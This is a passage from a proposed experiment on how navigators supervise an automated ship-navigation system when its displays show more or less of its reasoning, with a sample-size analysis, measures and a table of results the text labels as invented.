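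In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Tests should therefore include some failures that begin soon after the navigator takes over the watch, before they have had time to understand the surrounding traffic.

The study would need 48 licensed navigators, eight for each of the six possible orders of the three displays. Because every navigator would use all three, this would give a slightly more than 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent at one deadline, if a navigator's success with one display does not depend on success with another. The study would still miss smaller improvements that might be worth having.

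The main measure would be the share of failures in which the navigator acted early enough, and turned far enough, to pass at a safe distance. The researchers would also count how often navigators interrupted a correct manoeuvre, since someone who stopped every turn would catch every failure. Eye tracking would show how long navigators looked away from the window. The researchers could measure understanding without pausing the task by having a colleague ask over the radio what the ship was about to do. The colleague would ask only during correct manoeuvres, so that the question did not alert the navigator to a failure.

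The invented results below show three possible outcomes. Each cell gives the percentage of failures that navigators corrected in time when they had six minutes and when they had 90 seconds.

| Display | Reasons help | Reasons get in the way | The answer depends on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruments | 50 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 30 |
| Plan and detected ships | 55 / 35 | 75 / 60 | 55 / 55 |
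| Plan, detected ships and reasons | 85 / 65 | 50 / 30 | 85 / 25 |

The first pattern would support showing the system's reasoning, as long as navigators did not also interrupt correct manoeuvres more often. The second would support showing less. If navigators with the fullest display also spent less time looking out of the window, competition for attention would be the likely explanation for this second pattern. The third would mean that each view is right for a different amount of available time, and a designer would have to decide when to remove the reasons from the screen.

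Failures would still be far too common even in this study. A navigator who has seen the system fail will watch it more closely afterwards, so the researchers should also report separately how each navigator handles the first failure they see. Only 16 navigators would see their first failure with any one display, which is too few for a firm answer. But if navigators handled first failures much worse than later ones, that would be a warning that the other results overstate how well people supervise a system they have come to trust.
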